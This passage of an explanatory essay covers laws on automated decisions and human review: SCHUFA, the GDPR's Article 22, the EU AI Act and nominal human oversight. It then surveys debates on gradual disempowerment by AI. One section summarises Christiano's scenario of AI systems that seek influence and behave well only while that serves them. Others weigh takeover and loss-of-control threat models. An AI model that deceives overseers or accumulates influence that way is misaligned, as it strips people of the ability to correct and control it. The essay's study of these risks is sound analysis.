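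SCHUFA had argued that the decision was the bank's because the bank had formal authority over it, but the Court looked at who had effective control. A bank employee's signature on a refusal is no longer enough to show that a human made the decision if the score had already determined it.

The test's weakness is that it depends on facts the credit bureau may not control. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about lenders. Suppose one bank refuses 97 of every 100 applicants with a low score and another refuses 60. The bureau calculates the score the same way for both, but it may have made a decision in the first case and not in the second. The Court did not set a percentage for "strongly". Lenders also have a reason to describe the score as one factor among many.

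### An explanation for a €10 contract

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her too low. A court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given her meaningful information about the logic behind the rating, and another court then had to decide what it must tell her. The second court referred the question to the CJEU in February 2022, and the CJEU answered it in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025).

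According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the firm must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because few people could learn anything from it. The Court suggested telling people how much the result would have changed with different data. A customer might learn, for example, that she would have passed with one fewer change of address in the past two years.

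A firm that claims trade secrecy must show the protected information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see. National law cannot rule out access in every case involving a trade secret. Eric Loomis, sentenced in Wisconsin with the help of a secret score, had no comparable right. His appeal led to a written warning in later reports, but the warning does not explain individual ratings.

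### What lawmakers changed in 2025 and 2026

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, then rewrote Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, so, at least on paper, the parking clerk's signature would no longer take the town outside the rules. But the Act also lifted the general ban on solely automated decisions, which would give the town less reason to keep the clerk. British organisations may now automate most significant decisions if they tell people about it and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data such as health records.

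In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as a list of situations in which automated decisions are allowed, and relaxing the exception for contracts. A lender who says that automation is "necessary" for a loan faces the objection that a member of staff could have assessed the application. Under the Commission's explanation, which appears in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), the availability of a human would not prevent the lender from automating the decision.

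The Council, which represents the member states' governments, seems to have been less keen on changing Article 22. The campaign network EDRi welcomed the Council's first draft in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), saying that the changes to the article's structure appeared to have been removed. The Council announced its agreed position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). A summary by the Society for Computers & Law, *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, lists several amendments to the GDPR but none to Article 22. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), and the two must then negotiate. The 2016 text and the SCHUFA judgment continue to apply until they finish.

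Colorado passed an AI law in 2024 that covered decisions about loans, jobs and housing, among other things. If an AI system contributed to a rejection, the law would have let the person correct their data and, where technically feasible, appeal to a human reviewer. The legislature postponed the law's start from February to June 2026 and reportedly cut the law back that year.

### Oversight duties in the EU's AI Act

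Article 22 of the GDPR gives rights to the person affected by a decision, while the EU's AI Act of 2024 places duties on those who build and use "high-risk" systems, a category that includes most credit scoring and many systems that decide on public benefits. Under Article 14 of the Act, developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret and override their output, stop them, and stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Under Article 26, organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

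These duties apply even when a person makes the final decision, so they avoid the problem with "solely". They cover workload in much less detail. An agency could train the parking clerk, give her an override button and still hand her two hundred letters a morning, although a strict regulator might say that she could not oversee the system effectively with that workload.

The Act's definition of AI leaves another gap because its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. The definition would probably have covered the Dutch childcare risk model, which learned from past cases, but not Robodebt's income averaging or Colorado's benefits tables, which both harmed many people.

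Most of the duties for high-risk AI were due to start in August 2026. That June the EU adopted a law postponing them, which took effect in July. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the duties will now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

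### How often people use these rights

Nobody knows how many people ask for a human to review an automated decision, because the GDPR does not require organisations to publish the number of requests or their results. Court cases are easier to find, but for a long time there were few. The CJEU first ruled on the scope of Article 22 in the SCHUFA judgment, 28 years after the directive that introduced the right across the EU and more than five years after OQ made her complaint.

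Lawsuits have sometimes exposed human reviews that were only nominal. In 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam heard claims from drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court was not persuaded that this review was more than symbolic and ordered Uber to explain the decisions. The drivers had the support of a union and a campaign group, which most people who lose an account or are refused a loan do not have.

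More general rules also help people. Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna (2022), writing for the Future of Privacy Forum, collected more than 70 judgments, regulators' decisions and other documents on automated decisions under the GDPR. They found that authorities often relied on the GDPR's requirements of lawfulness, fairness and transparency, including in cases that Article 22 did not cover. The Dutch regulator relied on such general rules in its finding against the childcare model.

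Poland offers some evidence of what happens when staff have the right to intervene but nobody checks how they use it. From 2014 its job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could get. Staff could change a profile that seemed wrong. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, found that they did so in about 0.6 per cent of cases. The staff may have agreed with most of the profiles, but the group also reported that they had heavy workloads and feared having to justify a change. Poland abandoned the system in 2019, after its constitutional court ruled against the system's legal basis.

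### Whether a human reviewer can make things worse

The American scholar Ben Green studied 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he argued that they fail to protect the public because they rely on people to catch a system's mistakes, which research suggests people often cannot do reliably. He also argued that the policies make it easier to adopt a flawed system, because an agency can answer its critics by pointing to the person who makes the final decision. That person then takes the blame if something goes wrong, even though she did not choose the system.

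In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted the use of a secret formula partly because a judge would weigh its score alongside other evidence.

Green proposed requiring an agency to show, before using an algorithm, that the algorithm suited the task and that the planned form of oversight had worked in tests. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan.

Part of his argument is hard to establish, since it implies that some systems would have met more resistance if governments could not point to a human reviewer. The Dutch legislature automated traffic fines without promising a review of each case, and Robodebt went ahead after the department had removed most of the staff checks. Governments that want the savings may therefore automate without promising human review. Human decision-makers are also not always passive. Virginia's judges rejected many of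 the recommendations they received, often to spare young defendants.

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, agree that lawmakers often add a person to a process without working out what she is supposed to do. But they point out that she could do more than correct errors. She might also explain the decision, slow the process down, or treat the applicant as someone who deserves a hearing. A reviewer who is bad at spotting a wrong score may still be good at listening to a woman whose letters went to another family's address. On this view, the law should specify the reviewer's job and give her what she needs to do it.

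The legal scholar Aziz Huq doubts that people should have a general right to a human decision. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he argued that human decisions can be just as opaque and biased as machine decisions, and that people would gain more from a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. OQ's case shows a practical difficulty with relying on that right alone, because she could not have known whether SCHUFA's score was well calibrated. The older, awkwardly worded right to a human decision got her question before a court.

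Green's remedy could also become a formality. A council that must approve forty algorithms a year may review them about as closely as the clerk reads her letters. But its members would at least see each system before it decided anyone's case, when it is still easier to reject.

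## What AI researchers draw from these cases

Some AI researchers worry that people could hand so many decisions to AI, each for a sensible reason, that they lose their influence over society without any AI system seizing power. They call this hypothesis gradual disempowerment. A court applying Article 22 doesn't assess this cumulative effect, because it looks at one refused loan or closed account at a time.

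History has played a fairly small part in the argument so far. Niu based his version on Chinese emperors and their eunuchs, but the main statement of the hypothesis relies more on economics and lists the study of past technological transitions as future work.

### Getting what you can measure

Paul Christiano gave an earlier version in *What failure looks like* (2019). He works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want. He starts from the fact that some goals are much easier to measure than others. For example, a police force can count reported crimes, but not all crimes committed.

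Suppose a benefits agency wants to make fewer mistakes. It can't count its mistakes, so it counts appeals. A program tries 1,000 versions of the refusal letter and keeps the one that leads to the fewest appeals. That letter may explain the decision unusually well, or it may make an appeal look hopeless. The agency couldn't tell which from its figures, and the second could happen without anyone intending it.

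Christiano expects machine learning to make trial and error guided by measures far more powerful, while people's reasoning about the future they want improves much less. For a while, people can notice when a measure has gone wrong and replace it. Eventually the system becomes too complicated for that, and repairing it takes more trial and error, guided by another measure. He thinks there may be no "discrete point" at which most people agree that things have gone wrong, partly because many will be getting richer.

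The second half of his essay is about AI systems that seek influence and behave well only while doing so helps them. Military leaders might give an order and find that nobody carries it out. None of the historical cases resembles this, since no benefits program or trading algorithm tried to keep its position.

In a comment on the essay, Carl Shulman doubted that the slow stage would last. He argued that people with reasonably well-behaved AI would use it to undo the damage, and that people who could no longer do so would soon lose nearly everything. Christiano agreed that the stage might look brief to an onlooker. He also thought the most likely outcome was that people would solve the alignment problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

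### The argument for gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) begins with why institutions serve people. People influence institutions by voting and choosing what to buy, but institutions also need their work. About 60 per cent of American GDP goes to labour. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate. States that rely on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them.

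Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to jobs that machines could not do. If AI could do nearly all mental work, workers would have far fewer jobs to move to. A government that relied on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them.

Competition would push institutions to hand decisions to AI even if their leaders had doubts. A company whose staff check every decision may lose business to one that lets AI decide, and a government may fear falling behind its rivals. People would also stop training for jobs they expected AI to take, which would make it harder to keep people in those jobs.

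Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one institution to protect people from another can move the problem elsewhere. For example, if the state taxes AI profits and shares them out, citizens have an income again, but they rely on a state that no longer depends on their work.

In the milder outcome, people remain prosperous and keep voting, while politicians rely on AI to draft laws and explain existing ones. In the worse one, people can no longer afford the land and energy they need to live. Either could happen even if every AI system did what its owner asked. Kulveit and colleagues consider this a threat to humanity's survival and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it.

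*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts a loss of influence as this kind of catastrophe only if it is also permanent, meaning that people have no realistic way left to regain it. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 70 per cent chance that AI replaces most work, a 50 per cent chance that institutions then stop serving people, and a 30 per cent chance that people could then never reverse this. The chance of all three is 10.5 per cent. Evidence for the first two figures does little to establish the third.

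### Which steps the cases can test

The history of benefits software, risk scores and automated trading bears on some steps of this argument much more than others.

| Step | What the cases show | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions serve people partly because they need them | Very little, since these institutions still relied on people as taxpayers, voters or customers | Whether institutions would neglect people they no longer needed |
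| AI removes that need | Software replaced many caseworkers and floor traders | Whether AI could replace most workers |
| Competition rewards delegation | The New York exchange lost business while its rivals were faster | Whether common rules could restrain rival countries |
| Control erodes without a takeover | Officials kept formal authority after losing effective control | Whether a whole society could lose control this way, and permanently |

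The evidence on the last step is strong for single offices. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, help explain why that evidence may not extend to a whole society. They define control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably achieve them, and point out that people can lose it at one level while keeping it at another. The parking clerk no longer determined who got a permit, but the town council could still change the by-law or scrap the program. Colorado's leaders struggled to correct individual rules but could still decide to replace the whole system.

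When people took back control from these systems, they used courts, legislatures and budgets that were still under human control. Kulveit and colleagues worry that people could lose control of those too. The cases cannot show whether losing control of many individual systems would eventually add up to losing control of all three.

The cases also give mixed evidence on whether competition drives delegation. Fannie Mae adopted credit scores partly because lenders were sending it loans that Freddie Mac had refused. But the Dutch student grants office and the federal parole board delegated decisions without having any competitors. Reducing competition might therefore slow delegation without stopping it. Common rules can restrain competitors, as price bands did for American exchanges, but those exchanges all answered to one regulator.

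### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect institutions to have much more time. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously but remained tools under human control.

In a presentation of these ideas, Narayanan separates the invention of a technology from the products people build with it and from its spread through society. A language model is an invention, and a code editor that uses one is a product. Some people soon use the editor to make simple apps, but organisations take longer to change how they work. Factory owners, for example, needed decades to benefit fully from electricity because they had to redesign their factories around it.

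Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They cite a program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases when outside researchers checked it in a hospital. Failures like this make hospitals cautious, and regulators can require evidence before allowing wider use.

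Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish what an AI system can do from the power that people give it. As AI takes over more tasks, they expect more human work to consist of instructing and supervising it. People can limit a system's permissions, audit its work and build in automatic cut-offs without approving every action. Companies that lose control of their products risk losing customers and attracting regulators. They take harms such as growing inequality and concentrated power seriously, but would rather make society better at recovering from shocks than base policy on one forecast of superintelligence.

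*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, their companion essay of September 2025, adds that nobody can work out a technology's social effects from the technology alone. Most observers did not expect so many people to take up AI companions, and the election manipulation that many predicted had not happened.

The cases are better evidence that such changes happen slowly than that people stay in control of them. Parole scoring took half a century to reach the federal board, and the Dutch grants office took about two decades to automate its decisions. The grants officers still lost control, and the slow pace may have made the loss harder to notice. A slow change can also speed up near the end. The New York exchange lost most of its share of trading within five years, decades after electronic trading began.

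Institutions did adapt, but often only after people had been harmed. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies.

### Objections to the disempowerment argument

The economist Tyler Cowen called the argument one of the smarter ones he had seen but was "very far from convinced". In *Gradual Empowerment?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025), he asks when humans were ever in control. He argues that an individual has almost no bargaining power against a society united against him, but societies seldom unite that way, so this rarely harms him. Cowen sees no reason to expect AI systems in China and America to collude against people either.

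His objection is stronger against a conspiracy than against the process Kulveit and colleagues describe, which doesn't require collusion. Competing American mortgage lenders came to rely on the same score because they wanted to sell their loans to the same buyers.

In *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, Tom Davidson objects that the argument must either assume misaligned AI or end with a few people holding most of the power. If AI takes over all work, wages disappear, but the income goes to the people who own the AI, and they can have AI invest for them. Even if AI systems earned money of their own, governments could tax it heavily. Davidson accepts that most people might lose influence this way, but he cannot see why presidents and the heads of AI companies would lose it too, especially if truthful AI could warn them. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about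 a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

The 1982 study of American cities found that computers mostly strengthened officials who were already powerful, which is closer to what Davidson expects. His confidence in people at the top is harder to reconcile with Colorado, where agency heads had full authority over hundreds of incorrect rules they did not know about.

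Davidson also thinks it could be a grave mistake not to hand decisions to AI that is more competent and better motivated than people. Aghion and Tirole's model supports him when the subordinate is competent and shares the superior's interests. A superior who never checks gets 94% of the possible benefit if her subordinate is informed 99% of the time and prefers the same option as her 95% of the time. If their interests later diverge and they agree only 50% of the time, she gets about half. Her override rate is zero in both cases, so she can't detect the change from it. Delegation to well-aligned AI is therefore much safer if somebody keeps checking a sample of its decisions.

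He also objects that people can deal with gradual problems as they appear, when they will understand them better and have more capable AI to help. Robodebt ended this way, after about four years. But this approach depends on people noticing the problem, and Niu's limited evidence suggests that failures may be less visible in countries with more advanced online services.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises the argument on sociological grounds. In his view, Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes the risk worse and leave out people who organise against it. He expects fear of advanced AI to cause conflict before such AI arrives, so history could branch, reverse or change suddenly. Campaigners, journalists and lawyers did force changes to several of the systems in these cases. Resistance was much weaker where few people knew about the change,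 as in the student grants office. But AI already gets far more public attention than grants software did.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a legal form for holding AI agents liable, responds to the disempowerment argument by saying that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) imagines a future in which people keep these powers but have lost control, because institutions have bypassed human judgment so often that nobody has the expertise to challenge a decision. Australians could vote throughout Robodebt, so voting rights alone do not show who has effective control, though they do give people a way to recover it.

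### How general AI differs from the earlier systems

Most of the earlier systems followed fixed rules, which critics could check if they could see them. In *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) point out that AI agents can plan, adapt and pursue a goal through a series of actions. They argue that having a person formally present does not make such a system accountable. These agents differ from older systems in degree, since the Dutch childcare risk model also learned from data, and nobody could explain Arkansas's home care algorithm.

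The earlier systems also did narrow jobs. People still drafted the statute that made the parole score official and answered prisoners' appeals. A general AI model could help write a benefits law, advise the minister on it, decide claims and draft replies to complaints. If the model was wrong about disability, the same error could affect all four tasks, and the complaints process might not catch it.

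It was usually clear who owned the earlier systems, even when nobody took responsibility for them. The SEC could fine Knight Capital, and Medicaid recipients in Tennessee could sue the director of the state's Medicaid agency. An AI agent may run on one company's model and another's software while acting for a third, and its operator can copy it thousands of times. A court may therefore first have to work out which agent did what, and for whom.

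In some ways AI is less worrying than these earlier systems. A language model can take account of unusual circumstances that the Dutch grants office's categories left out. It could explain a refusal in plain language, recheck old decisions cheaply, or help document software that no one understands any more. Such documentation might make it easier to stop using an old system, though the agency would need someone able to check it.

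### Signs of delegation to AI

The share of work that AI does is the easiest sign to report, and companies usually measure it themselves. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. That figure doesn't measure how closely the engineers read the code.

Override rates are better evidence of whether human review is more than nominal. In 2025 the non-profit METR published *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a trial with 16 programmers working on projects they knew well. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions, so their review was clearly not nominal. AI tools have improved a great deal since then, and programmers may reject fewer suggestions as the tools get better, whether or not they read them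 as carefully.

People with less experience may be worse at this. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 people security-related programming tasks. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure. The assistant was an early one, so the result is better evidence of misplaced confidence than of the quality of current tools.

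In benefit decisions, AI could also change who has to prove an error. According to Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* (2024), Nevada planned to have AI read the transcripts of unemployment appeal hearings and draft a decision for a human referee to review. The referee would still decide the appeal, but would have to find an error in the draft to reject it.

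*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines delegation in private life, using about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by the AI company Anthropic, which also supplied the data. It covers cases in which a chatbot might lead someone to a distorted view of reality, to value judgments that are not really their own, or to actions that conflict with their values. Relying on a chatbot's advice does not count by itself. The study found a severe risk in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, but a service with ten million conversations a day could still have thousands of such cases. Two of the study's authors had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

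It is harder to measure whether an organisation could still manage without AI. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) uses the term "capability debt" for what builds up when an organisation maintains its output by cutting the training, mentoring and review it will need later. It cites March 2026 testimony to a US Senate subcommittee in which Siemens, which sells industrial AI, presented the technology as an answer to more than 400,000 unfilled manufacturing jobs. A factory that uses AI to fill a vacancy dismisses nobody, but it loses a chance to train someone who could later check the AI's work.
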